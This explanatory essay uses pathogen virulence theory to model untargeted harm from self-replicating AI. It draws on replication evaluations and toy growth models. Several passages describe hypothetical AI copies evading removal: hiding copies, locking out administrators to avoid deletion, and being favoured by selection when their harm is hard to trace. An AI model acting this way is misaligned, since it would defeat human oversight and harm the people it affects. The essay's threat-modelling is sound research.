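# Invasive pathogens as a model for untargeted harm by self-replicating AI

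## What the comparison between pathogens and self-replicating AI claims

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. It thickens the skin and upsets the body's salt balance, which kills susceptible animals. *Bioclimatic and anthropogenic variables shape the occurrence of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* links the fungus to declines in more than 500 species and the presumed extinction of 90, though some researchers dispute these figures. The mountain chicken, a large frog, lost over 85% of its population on the Caribbean island of Dominica in less than 18 months, according to *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction*.

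The fungus kills frogs as a side effect of copying itself in an organ they cannot live without. Several researchers think self-replicating AI could harm people in a similar way. A self-replicating AI system sets up working copies of itself on other machines, where the copies can do the same. If such a system escaped the control of its developer and operator, its copies would take up hardware, electricity and other things people rely on, and people could suffer or die even though nothing was trying to hurt them.

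The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued for a version of this claim in PNAS in April 2026. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they reason that AI systems and humanity draw on the same resources, so any system that copies itself efficiently will in time take some that human survival depends on. Such a system would not need superior intelligence, just as the rabies virus needs no intelligence to manipulate its mammalian hosts. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry report that their critic Boudry accepts the threat from uncontrolled, evolving AI and disputes only how near it is. They answer that uncertainty is a poor reason to postpone cheap precautions. The exchange is mostly about timing and leaves the mechanism largely unexamined.

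Related ideas appear in earlier work. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) likened dangerous AI agents to an invasive species, whereas earlier accounts pictured one powerful system escaping from a laboratory. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans according to whether anyone intended to kill. In its unintentional scenario, solar panels replace farmland because they earn more, pollution that doesn't harm machines increases, and most people starve. But the machines also kill violent protesters "as pests". A scenario about side effects therefore includes deliberate killing, an easy inconsistency to introduce because "without targeting" can mean several things.

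### What "without targeting" can mean

Calling the harm done by a replicator (anything that copies itself) "untargeted" might mean that the replicator has no internal representation of the victim. It might also mean that the replicator represents the victim but does not intend to harm it, or that the replicator gains nothing from the harm.

Pathogens, the organisms and viruses that cause disease, do not represent or intend anything. Bonneaud and Longdon (2020), in *Emerging pathogen evolution*, trace the harm pathogens do to two processes, neither of which involves hostility. Pathogens exploit their hosts to persist and replicate, which damages the hosts much as people degrade land by living off it. Some symptoms also help spread the pathogen, as coughs and sneezes spread cold and flu viruses.

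It is less settled whether a pathogen gains from the harm. Biologists call the harm virulence, and usually measure it as the added death rate of infected hosts. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* explains that virulence by itself is a disadvantage to the parasite, because dead hosts are lost habitat. In the most influential theory, which *War and peace* compares with three others, a parasite must exploit its host to spread, and the host's death is an unavoidable drawback of that exploitation. But some harmful traits do benefit the parasite. *Evolution of virulence in opportunistic pathogens* discusses Levin and Svanborg Edén's distinction between direct selection, where a harmful trait helps the parasite exploit a host or reach a new one, and coincidental selection, where the trait evolved for some other reason. Tetanus is an example of coincidental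 virulence, because its bacterium normally lives in soil and the toxin that kills people evolved there.

An AI could differ from this pattern in whether it represents its victims, intends the harm, or gains from it. Language models learn from human writing and represent people in great detail. Suppose an AI copies itself onto a hospital's servers, reads enough of the files to identify the hospital, and slows the appointments system just by running. It represents its victims but neither intends the harm nor gains from it. If the slowdown happens to lock out an administrator who would have deleted the copy, the AI gains from the harm without intending it. If it locks her out in order to keep running, it both intends the harm and gains from it. An AI acting on a mistaken belief might also do harm on purpose and gain nothing. The only impossible combination is intending the harm without representing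 the victims.

The intention can also come from a person. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes humans deliberately releasing self-replicating agents from an AI replicating on its own initiative. It adds that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate. The comparison with pathogens concerns AI that nobody is directing at a victim.

By-product harm results from copying or taking resources and brings the replicator no benefit in itself. Instrumental harm is done on purpose because it helps to reach another goal, such as avoiding shutdown. A commenter in the online debate *But why would the AI kill us?* drew much the same contrast. The commenter guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, a weak motive, whereas developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many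 people incidentally. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes more strategic behavior, in which an AI might hide copies where nobody would look, such as in a solar-powered trailer in a desert, so that it would survive even if people shut down the internet. Hiding a copy harms nobody, but attacking the people who come to remove it would be instrumental harm.

By-product harm should grow with the amount the copies consume, while instrumental harm should depend on how much people are in their way. Some harms fit neither category. A cough helps the virus that causes it, so it is not merely a by-product, but it is not instrumental either, because the virus has no goals. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, avoids this problem by defining selfishness as behaviour that increases self-propagation at the expense of others. That definition covers the fungus,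 the cough and a scheming AI, so it helps identify what they have in common but is too broad to predict which kind of harm to expect.

### What a self-replicating AI needs

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Copying the file of weights copies the model, but the file does nothing until it runs on suitable chips, which supply processing power, called compute. To act in the world, the model also needs a surrounding program, often called scaffolding, that carries out the actions specified in the model's output and feeds the results back to it.

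In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) therefore define one unit of an AI population as a model together with the memory, tools and compute it needs to set up further units. Copying a model's weights adds to their count only if it results in another active system. A controller and its helpers count as one unit if they act as one system.

A population of copies can shrink even when copying works, because copies also disappear when they run out of budget, lose access to a machine, or are detected and removed. For copies that act independently, Crawley and Tanaka let *q* be the probability that one copy's attempt to add more succeeds, κ the average number it adds on success, and μ the fraction of existing copies that disappear in the time an attempt takes. The population grows when κ*q* is greater than μ. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each success adds two copies, κ*q* is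 0.2, and the population shrinks if more than a fifth of the copies disappear in that time. The ratio κ*q*/μ is the number of new copies that one copy makes on average before it disappears. Epidemiologists use a very similar quantity, the reproduction number (R0), which is the average number of new infections that one infection causes in a fully susceptible population. The infection spreads when R0 is above 1.

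Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the usual name for this ability, "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. A system has ARA to the extent that it can, on its own, make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, install its weights and scaffolding on new systems, improve itself, and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another. They left out a system's ability to steal its own weights or escape its developer's control, because the weights might already have leaked. They argued that once a system can multiply out of reach, a risk assessment has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years.

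The UK government's AI Security Institute later defined replication differently. Its *RepliBench* tests break replication into obtaining the weights, deploying them on new machines, acquiring money or compute, and persisting on those machines without coming back under human control. By then, 27 nations at the AI Seoul Summit had named autonomous replication and adaptation among the capabilities that could pose severe risks, according to a 2024 METR essay that the Longterm Wiki reproduces in part.

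The METR essay calls an AI rogue when no human or human organisation controls it. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* instead defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. METR's definition is better for judging the comparison with pathogens because it leaves open whether a rogue AI does any harm.

### Where the parts correspond

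A host is what a replicator lives on and needs in order to copy itself. A bystander is a person or thing that a replicator harms but doesn't need in order to copy itself.

| | Pathogen | Self-replicating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Fungus, bacterium or virus | Model weights with scaffolding and memory |
| Host | A living body | A computer |
| Food | The host's tissue or cell machinery | Compute, and the electricity and money behind it |
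| Bystander | For example, a person with tetanus | People who depend on the same machines, power or land |
| What kills the replicator | Immune defence, drugs, or the host's death before transmission | Shutdown, deletion, loss of access or funds |

The comparison fits poorly at its most important point, the relationship between host and victim. A frog is the fungus's host, food supply and victim, whereas an AI's host is a machine. If the copies overload a server until it crashes, they harm themselves by damaging their host, as a pathogen does when its host dies too early. If a data centre full of copies draws so much power that a household loses its heating, the people in the house are bystanders, and the AI would lose no machines if they died.

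Calling people bystanders is a simplification, and it is more accurate for any given individual than for humanity as a whole. An AI population needs some people to make chips, run power stations and replace failed disks until machines can do all of this.

People also appear in the table's last row because they shut AI systems down. In an infected animal, the immune system plays that role, and pathogens have inherited ways of evading or suppressing it. An AI that has an internal model of people could also work out which of them are about to delete it. Harm to the same people would then be instrumental rather than a by-product.

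Choosing a different replicator would change the table again. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a fragment of text that provokes unsafe behaviour passes from one AI session to the next. The infected host is the session, and the model's weights don't change. When the replicator is a whole model, not every computer can host it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware.

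### How to test the analogy

Counting the similarities between pathogens and self-replicating AI does not show whether the comparison is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. "Has the same colour as" among swans and "is congruent with" among line segments have the same logical properties, but the fact that swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

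In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed writing an analogy as two columns, with similarities running across them and causal relations running down each one. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the causal relations give each side its internal cohesion. Hesse required that any feature carried from one side to the other be causally connected to the known similarities, and that no difference between the sides affect an essential part of that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. On Hesse's account, the analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved. Paul Bartha later refined the procedure by first spelling out the connection that produces the result on the familiar side, then asking whether anything it relies on is known to be missing on the other.

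The pathogen's copying harms the frogs because three conditions hold: the copying uses up or disrupts something, the frogs depend on that thing, and their decline does not stop the copying soon enough to save them. The same conditions would have to hold for self-replicating AI to harm people in this way, and three differences between the cases make it doubtful that they would.

The most obvious difference is that AI feeds on compute, not human bodies, so its copying reaches people only through a resource they share with it, and the harm depends on how scarce that resource becomes. A second difference is that an AI can plan and adapt within its own lifetime, whereas a pathogen population changes by mutation and selection. An AI might therefore foresee the damage and avoid it, or it might find the damage useful. Third, a pathogen that kills its host too quickly loses chances to infect the next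 one, a limit that Bonneaud and Longdon treat as central to how virulence evolves. An AI may face no such limit when the victims are bystanders, so this difference from pathogens makes the worry worse.

Even a sound analogy may show only that a hypothesis deserves investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from assigning the hypothesis a probability. Anything more has to come from evidence, and each kind has limits. Field records of invasive disease can establish that a replicator without aims has wiped out a host, but they overrepresent the worst outbreaks because, as Bonneaud and Longdon point out, infections that do little damage often go unnoticed. Evolution experiments can isolate a cause, but in organisms that cannot plan. Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers without human help, match the AI column on hosts and bystanders,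 but people wrote them.

Laboratory tests of AI replication measure ability. Kinniment and colleagues overrode their models' refusals for that reason, so their results are weak evidence of what the models would do unprompted. The AI Security Institute notes that a model probably needs to be able to do the component tasks to replicate, but might still fail even if it can do them all. Incidents outside the laboratory show what AI systems did without an experimenter asking, but they seldom show how often this happens.

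Arguments about whole populations of AI go furthest beyond what has been observed. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models in theoretical ecology, and Crawley and Tanaka call their own model a toy theory that makes no precise predictions. Mathematical models of virulence also depend on their assumptions, but biologists have debated those assumptions for decades, and the models can show exactly when a victim's death reduces the replicator's own spread.

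## Mathematical models of virulence, when the replicator needs its victim and when it does not

For most of the twentieth century, biologists expected parasites to become harmless to their hosts. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* (Kun, Hubai et al., 2023) traces the idea to the American pathologist Theobald Smith. Smith thought that a pathogen gains nothing by killing its host and loses the body it was spreading from, so milder strains should win in the end and deadly diseases should be young ones. The idea was hard to refute. Malaria and tuberculosis are both old and deadly, but *The evolution and maintenance of virulence in microparasites* (Levin, 1996) points out that defenders of the idea could answer that these diseases had not yet been with humans long enough.

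In *Coevolution of hosts and parasites*, Anderson and May (1982) were surprised that most medical and ecological textbooks asserted, without support, that well-adapted parasites evolve to be harmless. Natural selection seldom produces such restraint, because a strain that holds back leaves more of the host, and more hosts, for strains that don't. According to McMaster University's lecture notes *Evolution of virulence, part I*, short-term selection among individual parasites will often raise virulence, even if the host population and the parasite later die out together.

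### Spreading fast or spreading for long

Anderson and May replaced the old idea with a count of the new infections that one infected host causes. The host stops spreading the pathogen when it dies of something else, recovers, or dies of the infection. Call the daily rates of these three events μ, γ and α, so that α is the virulence. Together they end infections at a rate of μ + γ + α a day, and an infection lasts 1/(μ + γ + α) days on average. If the host infects β others a day in a population where everyone is susceptible, then

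R0 = β / (μ + γ + α)

If nothing links these rates, Smith was right. Virulence appears only below the line, so any reduction in α raises R0. Anderson and May objected that the rates are linked. A pathogen that multiplies faster in the body usually sheds more copies of itself and also does more damage, which makes transmission a function of virulence:

R0 = β(α) / (μ + γ + α)

This is the virulence trade-off. Faster spread costs the pathogen a shorter infectious period, because its host dies sooner.

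Once a disease has settled at a steady level, selection favours the strain with the highest R0. That strain can persist on fewer susceptible hosts than its rivals need, so it uses up hosts until the rivals disappear. *Death is overrated* (Kennedy, 2023) notes that this rule can fail if several strains share one host, if hosts cluster in space, or if hosts differ from one another.

The virulence that evolves then depends on how steeply transmission rises with virulence. Suppose μ + γ is 0.1 per day and β = √α, so that quadrupling virulence only doubles the transmission rate.

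| Virulence α (per day) | New infections a day, β | Average length of infection | R0 | Share of hosts killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.16 | 8 days | 1.26 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 5 days | 1.58 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 2 days | 1.26 | 80% |

The mildest of these strains keeps its hosts alive longest but infects too few others each day. The deadliest infects others twice as fast as the middle strain but has only two days to do so. At the peak, a small increase in α raises the transmission rate by the same proportion as it shortens the infection, which gives the condition dβ/dα = β/(μ + γ + α). For β = √α this becomes 1/(2√α) = √α/(0.1 + α), so α = 0.1. A strain with this α kills half the hosts it infects, so an intermediate optimum need not be mild.

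Anderson and May applied the idea to myxoma, a virus released to control rabbits in Australia and Britain. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* explains that they held transmission constant, and that more virulent strains benefited instead because surviving rabbits took longer to clear them. An intermediate level of virulence was again best for the virus.

The peak exists because the square-root curve flattens as virulence rises. If transmission is instead proportional to virulence, say β = 2α, R0 becomes 2α/(0.1 + α). It is 1 at α = 0.1, 1.6 at α = 0.4 and 1.98 at α = 10, and it keeps rising towards 2. No intermediate virulence is best, so virulence evolves upward until it meets some biological limit that the formula leaves out. The same happens if transmission accelerates as virulence rises, according to *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer*.

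Much of the theory of virulence depends on a bend in the curve relating transmission to virulence, but biologists have seldom measured that curve for real pathogens. Kun and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis that found roughly the relation the theory requires, but the result was based on nine studies and was not statistically significant.

While a disease is still expanding through fresh hosts, selection favours the strain whose infections multiply fastest each day, rather than the one with the highest R0. This daily growth rate is β minus the rate at which infections end. In the square-root example it equals √α − 0.1 − α, which is highest at α = 0.25, two and a half times the virulence that wins in the long run. The trade-off model predicts that epidemics should favour more virulent strains than steady, long-established disease does (Ebert and Bull, 2008).

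In *Host-Parasite Relations, Vectors, and the Evolution of Disease Severity* (1983), the biologist Paul Ewald asked which diseases should be the most severe. A cold spreads when an infected person meets other people, so a cold that keeps its host in bed spreads less, but a mosquito can carry malaria away from someone too ill to stand. Ewald therefore expected insect-borne diseases to be more severe. In *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (2015), Cressler, McLeod and colleagues report that later models did not confirm this as a general rule, because the result depends on how each route of transmission changes as the host gets sicker. The models support Ewald better for pathogens that can survive outside a host, where most predict that spread through the environment raises virulence.

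The square-root example shows why. Ebola can spread from corpses, so suppose that each host the infection kills causes one further infection after its death. The pathogen's best virulence then rises from 0.1 to about 0.19 a day, and the share of hosts killed from 50% to 65%. A host's death still reduces the number of infections it causes, but by less than before.

### How little a host's death can cost

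Kennedy measures how much a pathogen's spread is reduced by killing hosts, using the infection fatality rate *F*, the share of infected hosts that the infection kills. In the model above, *F* = α/(μ + γ + α), and killing hosts lowers R0 by exactly the fraction *F*, compared with a strain that spreads equally fast and kills nobody. For a virus that kills one infected host in a thousand, R0 is 0.1 per cent lower.

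Killing a small share of its hosts barely reduces a virus's spread. Kennedy imagines a virus like those that cause common colds, which kills almost no one, lasts five days and infects one new person a day. A mutant that infected 1.01 people a day would outcompete it even if the mutant killed nearly 1% of its hosts, a larger jump in lethality than the one from a cold to Covid-19. If it infected 1.10 people a day, it could kill 9%, close to the fatality rate of the SARS virus of 2003. No cold virus has ever evolved this way. Either these viruses can hardly become more transmissible, which Kennedy finds implausible, or something other than the death of their hosts restrains them.

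Pathogens that are already very lethal need a much larger increase in transmission to offset a rise in fatality. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of surviving hosts, so transmission would have to double, whereas a rise from zero to 5% needs only about 5% more transmission. Myxoma is one of the very lethal pathogens, and the chytrid fungus may be another, since Kennedy mentions field estimates of 30% or higher in one rainforest frog. For less lethal pathogens, Ebert and Bull (2003), in *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*, had already judged the mechanism too weak to change virulence quickly or by much.

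Host death limits some pathogens but hardly affects many of the familiar ones. The contrast between a pathogen that must spare its host and an AI that need not spare anyone therefore starts from a doubtful premise.

### Victims the pathogen does not need

People catch rabies from dogs and other animals and almost never pass it on. Biologists call such a victim a dead-end host. Ebert and Bull give rabies, Lyme disease, West Nile virus and anthrax as human examples. The death of a rabies patient does not reduce the virus's spread, because the patient would not have infected anyone.

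Suppose, using invented numbers, that an infected dog infects an average of 1.2 other dogs and 0.01 people, and that an infected person infects nobody. Then 100 infected dogs infect 120 dogs and one person, and those 120 dogs infect 144 dogs and 1.2 people. The infection grows by a factor of 1.2 in each round, whether the people recover or die. A mutation that changed only how the virus affects humans would leave that factor unchanged, and one that changed its effect on both species would spread or vanish according to its effect in dogs.

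Natural selection therefore gives no reason to expect the harm to be large or small. Ebert and Bull argue that accidental infections in general have unpredictable effects on the new victim, because the genes responsible evolved under other conditions. Over about fifteen years, untreated fox tapeworm infection kills nearly everyone who has it. Cowpox, which milkmaids caught from cows, is so mild that Edward Jenner could use it to immunise people against smallpox.

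Researchers compared established pairings of host and parasite with new ones and found that the new ones were less harmful on average, though a few were very harmful. Nearly all hosts resist nearly all parasites. If people are not the hosts of a self-replicating AI, selection will not protect them from it, but that alone does not make the AI dangerous.

Some of this harm is coincidental virulence, like that of the tetanus toxin. Levin and Svanborg Edén set out the idea in *Selection and evolution of virulence in bacteria* (1990), and Levin later compared the traits behind it to the spandrels of a church, the gaps between arches, which painters decorate but which exist only because of the arches. He wrote that it would be difficult to explain the botulism toxin by selection for killing people who eat badly canned food. The bacterium lives in soil and, according to *Evolution of virulence in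 opportunistic pathogens*, cannot grow inside a human or spread from one.

A trait that harms the host can persist even when the harm is also bad for the microbe. Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* carry sticky molecules that help them settle in the intestine. In the urinary tract, the same molecules set off a painful inflammation that may clear the bacteria out. Whether such a trait survives depends on how often the microbe ends up in each place and how much the trait helps or hurts it there. If a trait raises reproduction by 1% in the usual habitat and halves it inside a human, it still raises reproduction on average as long as fewer than roughly 2% of the microbes end up in humans.

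In Legionnaires' disease, a trait that evolved in another setting works well inside the victim. The bacterium *Legionella* lives in water, where it multiplies inside amoebae, and people catch it by breathing in contaminated droplets. Human immune cells called macrophages swallow bacteria much as amoebae do. *Dual Role of Mechanisms Involved in Resistance to Predation by Protozoa* (Sun, Noorian and McDougald, 2018) reviews how defences that bacteria evolved against single-celled predators also make them dangerous to people. Patients contribute almost nothing to the spread of *Legionella*, but it can still harm them because surviving inside a macrophage is similar to surviving inside an amoeba.

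The title *Coincidental Loss of Bacterial Virulence in Multi-Enemy Microbial Communities* (Zhang, Ketola and colleagues, 2014) indicates that evolution outside the victim can also make a microbe less harmful. The effect depends on whether the trait selected for elsewhere happens to hurt the victim or spare it.

Levin uses the term short-sighted evolution for a case that falls between harm to a host the pathogen needs and harm to a victim it doesn't. Poliovirus normally multiplies in the throat and gut and leaves the body from there. In a few patients it invades the nervous system, where it can cause paralysis but from which it almost certainly never reaches another person. Variants that can grow in nerve tissue have an advantage there during the infection, but they disappear when the infection ends or the patient dies. The pathogen harms a host it needs, and may spread less as a result. The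 evidence for this account of polio was mostly circumstantial when Levin wrote, but the logic is sound, because selection within a host favors variants that multiply well there even if they can't reach another host.

### A replicator that lives on machines

An AI that copies itself between computers stands to people roughly as *Legionella* does, in that its hosts are elsewhere. The formula below carries the models over to such a system. It is an illustration with invented numbers and not a published result:

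*R* = (*b* + *kh*) / (*m* + *dh*)

*R* is the number of new working copies that one copy sets up before it disappears, the same kind of quantity as Crawley and Tanaka's ratio for AI populations. A harmless copy sets up *b* new copies a day and disappears at a rate of *m* a day, for reasons such as expired accounts and wiped disks. A copy's harm to people is *h*, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for a fixed, serious level. *k* is the extra growth that comes with harm. For example, a copy that takes more of a hospital's processing power slows the hospital down and can use that power to set up more copies. *d* is the extra removal that harm provokes, because people who suffer look for the cause and shut it down.

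If *k* and *d* are both zero, *h* drops out of the formula. With *b* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.1, *R* is 2 whether a copy hurts nobody or kills. Selection does not act on the harm, just as it does not act on what happens to rabies patients, and other factors determine how large the harm is.

Now let harm come with some extra growth, *k* = 0.1. The result depends on how strongly people respond.

| Removal provoked by harm, *d* | *R* without harm (*h* = 0) | *R* with harm (*h* = 1) | Daily growth without harm | Daily growth with harm |
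|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 2.5 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| 0.08 | 2 | 1.67 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.5 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.86 | +0.10 | −0.05 |

Harm raises *R* whenever *k*/*b* is greater than *d*/*m*, that is, when it speeds up copying by a larger proportion than it speeds up removal. Here harm increases the rate of copying by half, so it raises *R* as long as *d* is below 0.05.

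Harmful copies keep their advantage when the response is weak. At *d* = 0.1 they lose to harmless copies, but with *R* = 1.5 they would still spread if they had the machines to themselves. They would die out only if *d* exceeded 0.2. At *d* = 0.08 the harmful copies multiply faster while there are plenty of free machines, for the same reason that epidemics favour virulence, but they fall behind once machines run short and *R* determines which copies win. A population of AI copies might do most of its harm before machines run short.

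When effects are linear, as they are here, selection pushes *h* to its maximum or minimum. An intermediate level requires a nonlinear effect, as it did for pathogens. People might tolerate small harms and react sharply to large ones. If the added removal grows with the square of the harm, so that *R* = (0.2 + 0.1*h*)/(0.1 + 0.1*h*²), *R* peaks at 2.12 when *h* is about 0.24. A public that tolerates small harms in this way would end up with a lasting nuisance.

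Removing copies without regard to harm can give the harmful ones an advantage. Suppose that *d* stays at 0.08 while routine clean-ups raise *m* from 0.1 to 0.18. *R* falls for every copy, but it is now 1.15 for harmful copies and 1.11 for harmless ones, so the harmful ones outcompete the harmless ones. Harmlessness is less of an advantage to a copy that is likely to disappear soon anyway. The trade-off model similarly predicts that parasites evolve to be more virulent when their hosts have short lives, though Ebert and Bull report that one experiment failed to confirm this. In the formula, removing copies faster still solves the problem, because neither kind can sustain itself once *m* exceeds 0.22.

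The harm in these examples is by-product harm. Instrumental harm, such as a copy locking out the administrators who would have removed it, would reduce removal and make *d* negative. At *d* = −0.05, *R* for the harmful copies would be 6.

These models describe evolution only if copies differ in how much harm they do and pass those differences on. Exact copies of one set of weights might not meet this condition. The formula would still show which kinds of system can spread, and an AI able to plan could do the same calculation itself.

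### When people notice the harm

Kennedy proposes that something like *d* restrains many ordinary pathogens. Sick people stay at home, and healthy people avoid those who look ill. He calls the lost transmission a detection cost, although it also covers people who simply feel too unwell to go out. If a fraction *D* of infections become noticeable, and each of these spreads less by a fraction *f*, then

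R0 = β(1 − *fD*) / (μ + γ + α)

The cold virus in the earlier example lasts five days and infects one person a day. A mutant that keeps the average patient at home for one of those days loses a fifth of its transmission, and would have to infect about 1.25 people a day on the other four to make up for it. A mutant that instead kills 1% of patients loses only 1% of its transmission, about a twentieth as much.

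The available measurements suggest that detection greatly reduces a pathogen's spread. In one study Kennedy cites, people with flu-like illness during the 2009 influenza pandemic cut their daily contacts by 75%. Across the human and animal studies he collects, detection reduces spread about as much as killing 20% to 80% of hosts would. The collection is small, and he acknowledges that researchers may have published mainly the striking results. Still, detection explains the mildness of colds far better than host death does.

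Wargo, Kurath and colleagues (2021), in *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs*, describe a case in which removal by people could hold back the deadlier strains of a pathogen, although the death of hosts did not. They infected rainbow trout with strains of a virus that kills farmed fish. The mildest strain killed about a quarter of the fish and the deadliest killed 85%. The fish released most of the virus in the first few days, before deaths began around day five, so killing the fish put the deadlier strains at little disadvantage. Fish also took longer to recover from the deadlier strains, which gave those strains the advantage overall.

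Fish farmers, however, often destroy a whole pond of fish once deaths pass a certain number. When the researchers added this culling to a mathematical model based on their data, the milder strains had the advantage. Culling put deadlier strains at a disadvantage that the deaths of the fish alone did not create. Because the model's farmers decided when to cull by counting dead fish, a strain could escape the cull by killing fewer fish or, in principle, by killing them in a way that nobody counted.

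According to Kennedy, better detection selects against virulence only as long as virulence and detection stay linked. It also has little effect if people notice few infections, hardly change their behaviour, or notice only after most transmission has taken place.

The condition matters a great deal for AI, because harm leads to removal only if people notice it and trace it to its source. Here *d* is the strength of the response, 0.1, multiplied by the share of harm that people notice and trace. If they trace all of it, *d* is 0.1 and the harmful copies have an *R* of 1.5, below the 2 of the harmless ones. If they trace one case in five, *d* falls to 0.02 and *R* rises to 2.5, with no change in the harm. In this example, selection favours concealment over harmlessness as long as hiding slows the copying by less than a fifth.

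Harm can be hard to trace without any deceit if it is spread thinly over many people or reaches them indirectly, such as through a higher electricity price or a slower hospital computer. People will make less effort to remove a copy that does this kind of harm than one that crashes a single server and gets the blame. Copies that do untraceable damage will therefore last longer, even if nobody designed them to be evasive.

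The selection also depends on people removing the harmful copies and leaving the harmless ones. If people respond by disconnecting a whole data centre, they remove both. The harm then also reduces the spread of harmless copies, so the difference between *R* with and without harm shrinks. This effect is weaker on trout farms, because all the fish in a pond are likely to carry whatever strain is killing them.

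### Whether AI would face a virulence trade-off

One argument for worrying about self-replicating AI is that it would face no virulence trade-off. The argument is right that a bystander's death does not by itself make any copy stop running sooner. In the pathogen's formula, the victim's death rate is in the denominator because the victim is also the host. When an AI runs on somebody else's server, the victim is not its host, so the victim's death rate does not belong in the denominator.

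But an AI faces almost the same trade-off with the machines that host it. A copy that takes more of a server's capacity may multiply faster, but it is also more likely to lose the server. Here α would be the rate at which a copy loses machines through its own activity, and the square-root calculation would apply with computers in place of rabbits. The trade-off protects machines but may not be good for people, because a copy that runs quietly and keeps its server working can go on drawing electricity for years.

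The argument also exaggerates the difference between AI and pathogens by assuming that the death of hosts is what keeps disease in check. Kennedy's figures suggest that host death does little to limit colds, influenza and most other common infections. They are probably restrained by how people react to being ill. People's reactions could restrain AI too, perhaps more strongly, since an administrator can delete a program outright while a patient with a cold can only stay at home. However, this restraint would be less automatic, because someone has to find an AI copy before deleting it, whereas feeling ill keeps a patient in bed even if nobody has identified the virus.

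If the harm reached the people who keep the copies' hardware running, the copies would also eventually run short of working hardware. Selection would hardly respond to this apparent trade-off between virulence and survival, because the shortage would come late and affect every copy alike, including those that had done no harm. A harmful copy would therefore lose no ground to its rivals. The evolutionary biologist George Williams, whom Ebert and Bull quote, wrote that natural selection is "not a mechanism that can anticipate possible extinction". An AI that plans could anticipate it, but we cannot tell from the equations whether it would respond by sparing people or by making itself independent of them.

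## Evolution experiments on how harmful replicators become

The trade-off model predicts that a pathogen's virulence will keep rising if killing its hosts faster does not reduce its transmission. A 2015 experiment with beetles came close to that result, and the beetles died out.

### Beetles and a parasite that must kill them

Rafaluk, Gildenhard and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid evolution of virulence leading to host extinction under host-parasite coevolution*, kept red flour beetles in tubes of flour with *Paranosema whitei*, a single-celled parasite. Beetle larvae pick up its spores from the flour. Infected larvae usually die before adulthood, and they release new spores only when they die.

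The researchers set up seven populations at each of three starting doses (100, 1,000 and 10,000 spores per gram of flour) and seven without the parasite. Every four weeks they started a new generation by transferring 100 pupae to a mixture of 11 grams of old flour, including any spores in it, and 5 grams of new flour containing the original dose of unevolved spores. All 21 infected populations died out, the high-dose ones by the third transfer and the low-dose ones by the fifth.

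The extinctions could have happened even without the parasite evolving, because spores had built up to around a million per gram in every infected treatment, a concentration that kills most larvae anyway. To test whether the parasite had become deadlier, the researchers exposed new larvae to equal doses of evolved and original spores. The parasites from low-dose populations, which had evolved for longest, all killed more larvae than the original. The difference was statistically significant for the four deadliest, but only late in the test, and a comparison of whole survival curves found no significant difference. Parasites from the intermediate dose gave mixed results. The evidence for the rise in virulence is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the extinctions.

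To test whether deadlier parasites produced fewer spores, the researchers counted the spores in dead larvae. They found no significant correlation. But they compared only five evolved parasites and the original, with three larvae for each, so they could easily have missed a real trade-off.

They then adapted equations by Anderson and May to the beetle's life cycle. Suppose every dead larva releases the same number of spores, however quickly it dies. With the rates in the model, a mild strain lets a third of infected larvae mature, which wastes those infections, while a strain ten times as virulent lets only about 8% mature. The deadlier strain produces more spores from the same number of infections and replaces the milder one, until a still deadlier strain replaces it. The researchers call this runaway virulence. When they assumed instead that faster killing leaves fewer spores per corpse,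 a deadlier strain could spread only if its spores also survived longer outside the host. They concluded that the lack of a trade-off between killing quickly and producing spores was the most likely explanation for what happened in the tubes.

The parasite outlasted the beetles, and its spores could still infect a beetle that arrived a year later. In the wild, wiping out a local population might therefore do the parasite little harm. A stored file of AI weights could similarly outlast the machines it ran on, although something would have to start it again.

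An earlier experiment with the same two species had the opposite result. Bérénos, Schmid-Hempel and Wegner (2012), in *Complex adaptive responses during antagonistic coevolution*, let five beetle populations evolve with the parasite for about 17 generations. The evolved parasites killed 25% of test larvae, compared with 45% for the original parasites, and produced less than half as many spores. The beetles had also become more resistant.

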